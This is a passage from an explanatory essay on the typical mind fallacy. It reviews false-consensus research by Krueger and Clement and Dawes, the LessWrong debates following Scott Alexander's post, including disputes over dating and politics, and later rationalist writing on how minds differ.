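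For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The average gap was 13 points without help and 9 points with both kinds of help, but that difference could be due to chance. Seeing the true figures cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, mainly because students learned to avoid extreme guesses.

The results also support Dawes. The students' estimates were only slightly related to the true figures, and that relationship nearly disappeared when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students' limited accuracy therefore came almost entirely from projecting. But students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with typical ones, and so made the largest errors. This fits Alexander's remark that the fallacy matters especially for LessWrong readers, whom he considers extreme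 outliers on psychological tests.

In another experiment, closer to the worked example, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students, who said whether they would have worn the sign and estimated how many people did. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty, and gave a new estimate each time. At first, those who would have agreed gave estimates 20 points higher than those who would have refused. The gap was still 15 points after they had imagined meeting twenty people who had all agreed. Krueger and Clement calculate that by then a student's own choice should make a difference of less than 5 points.

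Both groups also learned far too little from the twenty. Their final estimates were 67 and 52 percent, when the formula gives about 95. Part of the reason is that people are generally reluctant to learn from samples. Another group of students, who imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row from an urn, estimated that only 84 percent of the chips were blue. Three quarters of these students didn't change their estimate after the first chip. People seem to treat their own choice as far more informative than a single chip.

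The students may also have doubted that twenty people picked at random would all agree to something so embarrassing. That explanation works less well for a simpler experiment, in which each student learned how one other student had responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The two answers should have counted about equally in the student's estimate. Instead, the student's own answer shifted it by 21 points and the other student's by fewer than 10. The students expected the other person to project, but they didn't correct their own estimates for it.

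The false consensus effect is well established. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* describes it as reliable across 115 tests and says it persists even after people receive accurate information about others. The evidence that the effect exceeds what Dawes's argument allows is narrower. Krueger and Clement's experiments used American students, and some of their evidence comes from imagined encounters.

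### Friends as a sample

Learning about more people helps only if they are a fair sample. Friends are not a fair sample, because we tend to befriend people with similar backgrounds, interests and values, who often do behave as we would. Ross and his colleagues call this selective exposure and list it among the likely causes of the false consensus effect.

The survey of high school students that surprised Alexander, which he doesn't name, shows how badly judging others by oneself can mislead. About two thirds of the students had cheated, but he knew nobody who had. If he applied Dawes's formula to himself and ten friends, none of whom had cheated, he would estimate that 1/13 of students cheat, or about 8 percent. With fifty such friends, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. Each added friend would make his estimate less accurate, even though he was applying the formula correctly.

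This error differs from the one Krueger and Clement studied. Their students gave too little weight to other people's choices, whereas someone who treats his friends as a representative sample gives too much weight to theirs. Listening to more people corrects the first error but can make the second worse, unless those people come from outside his circle.

Commenters on the post suggested why someone who had never cheated might know of no cheaters. One argued that people who do well on tests have little reason to cheat and tend to have friends who also do well, while those who struggle may be embarrassed to tell high scorers that they cheat. He had attended what he called "a particularly awful school", where he finished his tests and openly passed them to his friends to copy. Another had never copied an answer but had stored forbidden formulas in his calculator, and wasn't sure whether that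 counted as cheating. Some of the gap between the survey and Alexander's impression may therefore exist because people hide their cheating or define it differently.

The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport studied this same example in 1931. They noticed that students who admitted to more cheating on an exam expected more cheating from others.

### The argument about dating

Alexander's most disputed example concerns what women want from men. He reports that some men say women prefer "alpha-male jerks" to their decent male friends, or want men to lie to them and trick them. Most of the women he knows call this nonsense. He sides with "the seduction people" (pickup artists, who teach and trade techniques for attracting women). He reasons that they have put a lot of work into it, that they report success, and that "unhappy romantically frustrated nice guys everywhere can't be completely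 wrong".

Alexander thinks the women who disagree are committing the typical psyche fallacy. Neither the women he asks nor those who write about the subject online represent women in general. The women he asks are the kind who talk about psychology with a shy, somewhat geeky man, and those who write online are well educated and have strong opinions about gender.

A commenter called Alicorn replied that pickup artists don't have a representative sample either. If they meet women at parties, clubs and bars, they won't meet those who spend their time gardening at home or playing Dungeons & Dragons with their brothers. Another commenter answered that pickup artists also approach women in bookshops, museums and grocery stores. Alicorn accepted the correction but noted that the sample still leaves out women who seldom go anywhere a stranger can easily approach them.

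Reports of success are also biased because they describe only the women who responded. A man who approaches thirty women and succeeds with three can truthfully say that his method works, even though it failed with 90 percent of them. A commenter with more than five years' experience of the seduction community argued that a theory can be useful without being true. He said that predicting 30 percent of women better than chance would greatly help a man who had no idea what women wanted. He added that pickup artists typically don't believe that women want men to lie to them, so Alexander had partly misdescribed the people he was trusting.

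Alexander conceded much of this. He wrote "You're right" and agreed that the techniques' success proves only that they work on enough women to keep pickup artists in business. He still thought the artists would have changed their methods if those women were a very small minority. He also maintained that people are too slow to believe that large groups think differently from them, whether the group is 20 or 60 percent of women.

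A later critic argued that Galton's discovery should have made Alexander trust everyone's judgements of other people less, but that he had lowered his trust only in women's judgements of women. Alexander replied by quoting his post, where he says he also believes many unflattering claims about men, even though they don't fit him or any man he knows.

His reply shows that he consistently distrusts his own circle, but it doesn't explain why he trusted the pickup artists' circle, as the critic noted. Research gives Alexander some reason to treat the two sides differently. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, people projected too much when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the other sex. Women may therefore be more likely than men to assume that other women are like themselves. But men can still be wrong about women if the women they have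 met aren't typical.

Alexander advised following the statistics, but he had a survey only for cheating and shoplifting. For dating, he had competing impressions. The experienced commenter did offer the right kind of evidence, citing research that found women are, on average, attracted to extraversion and dominance in men. The same commenter also mentioned some evidence that women find agreeableness attractive, which fits poorly with a general preference for jerks.

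## How rationalist writers have used the idea

Readers took up the wider idea despite the argument about dating. In late April 2025, *Generalizing From One Example* had 423 comments and 437 points, LessWrong's tally of readers' votes. Of the fifteen posts listed on LessWrong's *Typical Mind Fallacy* page, the next most popular had 252 points. About 150 later posts and comments linked to Alexander's post, on subjects as varied as close friendship, terrorism and learning mathematics. Some were only reading lists, so the links are better evidence that people knew the post than that they used its argument.

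### Political and moral disagreement

Alexander applied the idea to politics about six weeks after the original post. He had been arguing with Bill Swift about whether government should restrict noise on private property. Alexander thought that a noisy neighbour harmed him as surely as one who fired flaming arrows at his house, and he expected Swift to agree with that much. Swift answered that he lived on a noisy property and had stopped whining about it. Alexander decided that Swift had either never lived anywhere really noisy or was defying common sense to save his argument. Then he remembered that his own recent essay about this mistake had used noise as an example.

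Alexander went on to suggest that such differences between minds lie behind some political opinions, because people often start from a feeling and look for reasons afterwards. Taxes barely bother him, but wasted time makes him angry. He used to tell libertarians to stop whining and pay up, yet when Barack Obama proposed making students do community service, he wrote a scathing essay with libertarian-style arguments. He guessed that he would have been a libertarian under a feudal lord who took labour instead of money. On this account, someone considering a tax to help miners compares the pain of losing money with the pain of thinking about the miners, and neither pain may match the size of the real problem.

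Alexander advised being less confident on issues where one's own feelings are unusual. He became less sure that strict noise rules would benefit everyone, and he accepted that a higher tax would reduce other people's happiness more than his. This advice is sound even if his theory is wrong, since it depends only on people minding things to different degrees. The theory rests on his own case and a list of brain differences between liberals and conservatives. A commenter objected that such differences don't show that opinions come from "unchangeable anatomy", Alexander's phrase, and Alexander accepted the correction. Another pointed out that Americans of 1809 and 2009 differed politically far more than the modern left and right do, although their biology was much the same.

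Alicorn, who finds the smell of mint intolerable, raised a different problem. Even when people accept that someone's needs are unusual, they may use that as a reason not to accommodate them.

In March 2012 the economist Bryan Caplan recommended Alexander's original post on the economics website Econlib. One of Caplan's rules of thumb was that "Human heterogeneity is bigger than you think", and he wrote that Alexander explained it better than he ever had himself. He quoted the playground, teaching and dating examples at length, along with the figures that Alexander had wrongly attributed to Galton. One reader saw a tension with Caplan's moral intuitionism, the view that people can know some moral truths directly. If minds differ so much, two people's intuitions may conflict, and neither person can settle the matter by looking inward. An intuitionist can reply that some people are blind to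 moral facts as others are to colours. But both sides can accept a test for colour-blindness, and nobody has a comparable test for moral intuitions.

### Differences that nobody notices

Swift and Alexander knew that they disagreed, but other differences stay hidden because people learn to talk like everyone else. Alexander discusses these in *What Universal Human Experiences Are You Missing Without Realizing It?* (2014), a post on Slate Star Codex. He quotes someone with no sense of smell who didn't find out until about age fourteen. As a child, this person praised the smell of dinner, sniffed roses and held their nose to eat Brussels sprouts. Then, for a school assignment, they had to describe the Garden of Eden using all five senses, and the only word they could think of for the smell of a peach was "good".

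Alexander's friend Ozy did not know for years which foods they liked, because they thought "liking" a food was about status rather than pleasure. Alexander adds that he was slow to realize he was asexual because he assumed sex got better with practice. He also thinks antidepressants blunted his emotions for about five years as a teenager. At the time, he thought other people were being overexuberant.

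A smell test could confirm the first story, but the others depend on memory and on what people mean by their words. Alexander's account of taking antidepressants has one advantage over most reports about inner life, because he has been in both states and can compare them. A LessWrong commenter similarly described gaining depth perception and, with it, a new felt quality of depth. These reports make it more plausible that people differ in their qualia, as Berman thought, but they don't show that the philosophers who deny qualia lack anything.

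Alexander later questioned his own experience in *Concept-Shaped Holes Can Be Impossible To Notice*. He feels that he has emotions and genuine human connection, but people without mental imagery also thought they were missing nothing. *Men Will Literally Have Completely Different Mental Processes Instead Of Going To Therapy* applies the idea to advice. Alexander writes that people vary widely in their ability to hold something like a conversation with themselves, and that those who can't think through their problems systematically should probably tell them to someone who can, perhaps a therapist.

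### Different experiences of other people

*Different Worlds* (2017) adds that people can differ in how others treat them. As a trainee psychiatrist, Alexander compared notes with a colleague who treated the same kinds of patients with the same kinds of therapy. Her patients identified her with their parents and broke down crying, while his calmly analyzed their problems. Even patients who were too emotional for other therapists calmed down with him. When his supervisor remarked that he seemed uncomfortable with strong emotion, Alexander concluded that his patients had been unconsciously responding to that discomfort.

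Alexander came to doubt his professional opinions. He had believed that psychodynamic therapy, which looks for strong feelings about the past, was mostly ineffective, and that cognitive-behavioural therapy, which relies more on reasoned discussion, was very effective. All his patients had seemed to confirm this, but he may have been causing the behaviour he took as evidence.

Alexander gives two further reasons why people describe such different worlds. The first is that they interpret ambiguous behaviour differently. Paranoia makes people see hostility everywhere, while people with Williams syndrome, a rare condition, cannot distrust anyone. The second is that they have different social circles. He cites a figure that 46 percent of Americans are young-earth creationists, but thinks none of the hundred people closest to him are. He uses these ideas to explain why some women in technology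 write to him that they have never encountered sexism, while others report it in job after job. He looked for a pattern in the women's appearance, employers and politics and found none.

Alexander says that people on both sides are usually reporting their own experiences accurately. That could be true if they know different people or bring out different behaviour in them. If they interpret the same remark differently, though, at least one of them may be wrong about what it meant. The essay offers no way to tell these cases apart, so it gives no reason to dismiss either side's accounts. It does identify an error that a better sample wouldn't fix. Alexander could have corrected his impression of how common cheating was by meeting students outside his circle. But if people behave differently around him, even a random sample would mislead him, and he would have to find out how they behave with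 someone else.

### Collecting examples

In December 2011 Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, asked readers *How is your mind different from everyone else's?* He was thinking of writing an essay or a book of examples, partly to make the typical mind fallacy less common. He especially wanted differences that people had taken a long time to notice. The thread drew 267 comments.

One reader pictured numbers along a path with sharp turns. Their path for history turned at the fall of Rome and the French Revolution, but also at years that merely ended in 10 or 20. Two others saw digits in colour and agreed on the colours of 1, 2 and 3 but not the rest. Another described a relative with no conscious visual memory, who finds her way along a familiar highway by remembering facts, such as which exit comes after the radio tower. One reader had thought that "visualizing" an object just meant knowing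 what it looked like, until they read Alexander's post.

If such reports are accurate, even one shows that a certain kind of mind exists, and a reader of one may be slower to disbelieve the next person who describes the same thing. The thread can't show how common these minds are, because people with something remarkable to report are more likely to answer, as was true of Galton's correspondents.

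### Projection as a clue

In July 2012 a LessWrong user proposed using the fallacy to identify thieves among job applicants. Employers can't expect thieves to admit that they have stolen from work, but they could ask applicants what percentage of employees steal. If thieves assume that other people are like them, they should give higher figures.

Katz and Allport had found this pattern among students who cheated, but it reveals little about any one person. Suppose that one applicant in ten has stolen, and that thieves guess 43 percent on average while honest applicants guess 30. The gap of 13 points is the average that Krueger and Clement found for their personality statements. Suppose also that the guesses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. A thief is then more likely than an honest applicant to guess 50 percent by a factor of

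exp{[(50 − 30)² − (50 − 43)²] ÷ (2 × 20²)} ≈ 1.55.

If an applicant guesses 50 percent, the probability that they have stolen therefore rises from 10 percent to about 15 percent. If an employer rejected everyone who gave that answer, about 85 percent of those rejected would be honest.

Commenters also objected that the question's purpose is obvious, so a clever thief would give a low number, while someone whose colleagues had robbed them might honestly give a high one and lose the job. One commenter wrote that real personality tests look for a thief's excuses instead, for example by asking whether anyone could resist buying a stolen item if the price were low enough.

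Others mentioned a more careful method, Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum". People give their own answers and forecast everyone else's, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than the group forecast. By Dawes's reasoning, people should expect their own opinion to be more common than others think, so they can expect to do best by reporting it honestly.

### A rule for arguments

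Alexander treats the fallacy mainly as a source of false beliefs. In *You Don't Exist, Duncan* (2023), the LessWrong writer Duncan Sabien describes how it feels when other people make the mistake about him. When he was seven, his father dug his knuckles into Sabien's scalp during a play fight, then told him "That didn't hurt" as he clutched his head in pain. Decades later, he tossed a spare pillow to a woman who looked as if she could use one, and she accused him of doing it to feel useful. Almost daily, he hears that "no one does that" about things he does, or that everyone has an urge he has never felt. He takes such remarks to mean that people like him don't exist, or matter too little for anyone to consider.

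Sabien complains that people state guesses about his mind as facts. Following the statistics, as Alexander recommends, would not solve this, because a statistic can be right about most people and wrong about Sabien. Saying "most people", or asking him what he meant, would deal with most of his examples. He also objects to the claim that eyewitness testimony is unreliable, on the grounds that some people have eidetic memories. This example is less convincing, because a court that can't tell which witnesses have such memories still has reason to be wary of all of them.

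Yudkowsky replied that this kind of thing bothers him less because he is sure that Earth is wrong and that he isn't. He gave the example of a smoke alarm that wakes people at night because its battery is low. Sabien answered that he had little trouble believing this too, and that the pain seemed to come from being unable to go home.

The same month, Rob Bensinger linked to Alexander's post in *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines for discussion. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* responds that most such guidelines are sensible but not distinctively "rationalist", since the laws of probability and decision theory apply to every discussion. On that view, typical-minding is a mistake whether or not a community has a rule against it.

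### The atypical mind fallacy

LessWrong's wiki also names an opposite error, the atypical mind fallacy, which is believing that one's own mind is unlike anyone else's. In the thread *Experience of typical mind fallacy*, readers voted on how unusual their minds were, and after about fifty votes nobody had chosen "typical".

They may all have been right that they were unusual. Suppose that people vary on twenty independent traits, and that 80 percent of people fall within the normal range on each. Only 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, will be normal on all twenty. Being unusual in some way is therefore common, and an unusual person's reactions may still reveal something about other people's.

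People who feel unusual can also assume that others think as they do. One participant had long known that they thought differently from most people, but was still astonished that a new employee enjoyed having several projects at once. Another had known since childhood that they were clever but didn't notice that they were colour-blind until college. They suggested that people notice the differences that seem to explain their loneliness or frustration and miss the rest.

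A third participant argued that projection can make people feel alien. In their example, a gifted child asks a tired teacher a question he can't answer. He makes something up without realizing it, she tells him it makes no sense, and later he punishes her for interrupting. The child would have known what she was doing in his place, so she assumes he is knowingly abusing his power and concludes that other people are fundamentally unlike her. He actually has the same motives as she does, but less self-awareness. The example is invented, so it shows only how projection could have this effect. Another reader doubted the argument, saying that a smart child should be able to tell incompetence from malice and that people's motives sometimes do differ.

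The name of the fallacy is also easy to misuse. When someone argues from experience, an opponent can reply "you're typical-minding" without addressing the argument. The accuser may be making the same mistake by guessing how the other person reached their view. The charge is fairest against claims about everyone, which a single exception would refute, and much weaker against claims about most people. One LessWrong commenter, for example, used it against the statement that people must be living in a mental illusion to be terrified of the end of the world.

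The best reply to the misuse came from a participant in the thread on atypical minds. They wrote that having an unusual mind is no reason to answer "I have no idea" whenever someone asks what a normal person would think, because one's own view may be the only evidence available. Anyone who accuses another person of the fallacy should therefore offer better evidence, such as a survey or reports from people who differ. Knowing about the fallacy doesn't protect people much from committing it. Another commenter complained that LessWrong readers who were very familiar with it still couldn't accept that some people don't want to live forever.
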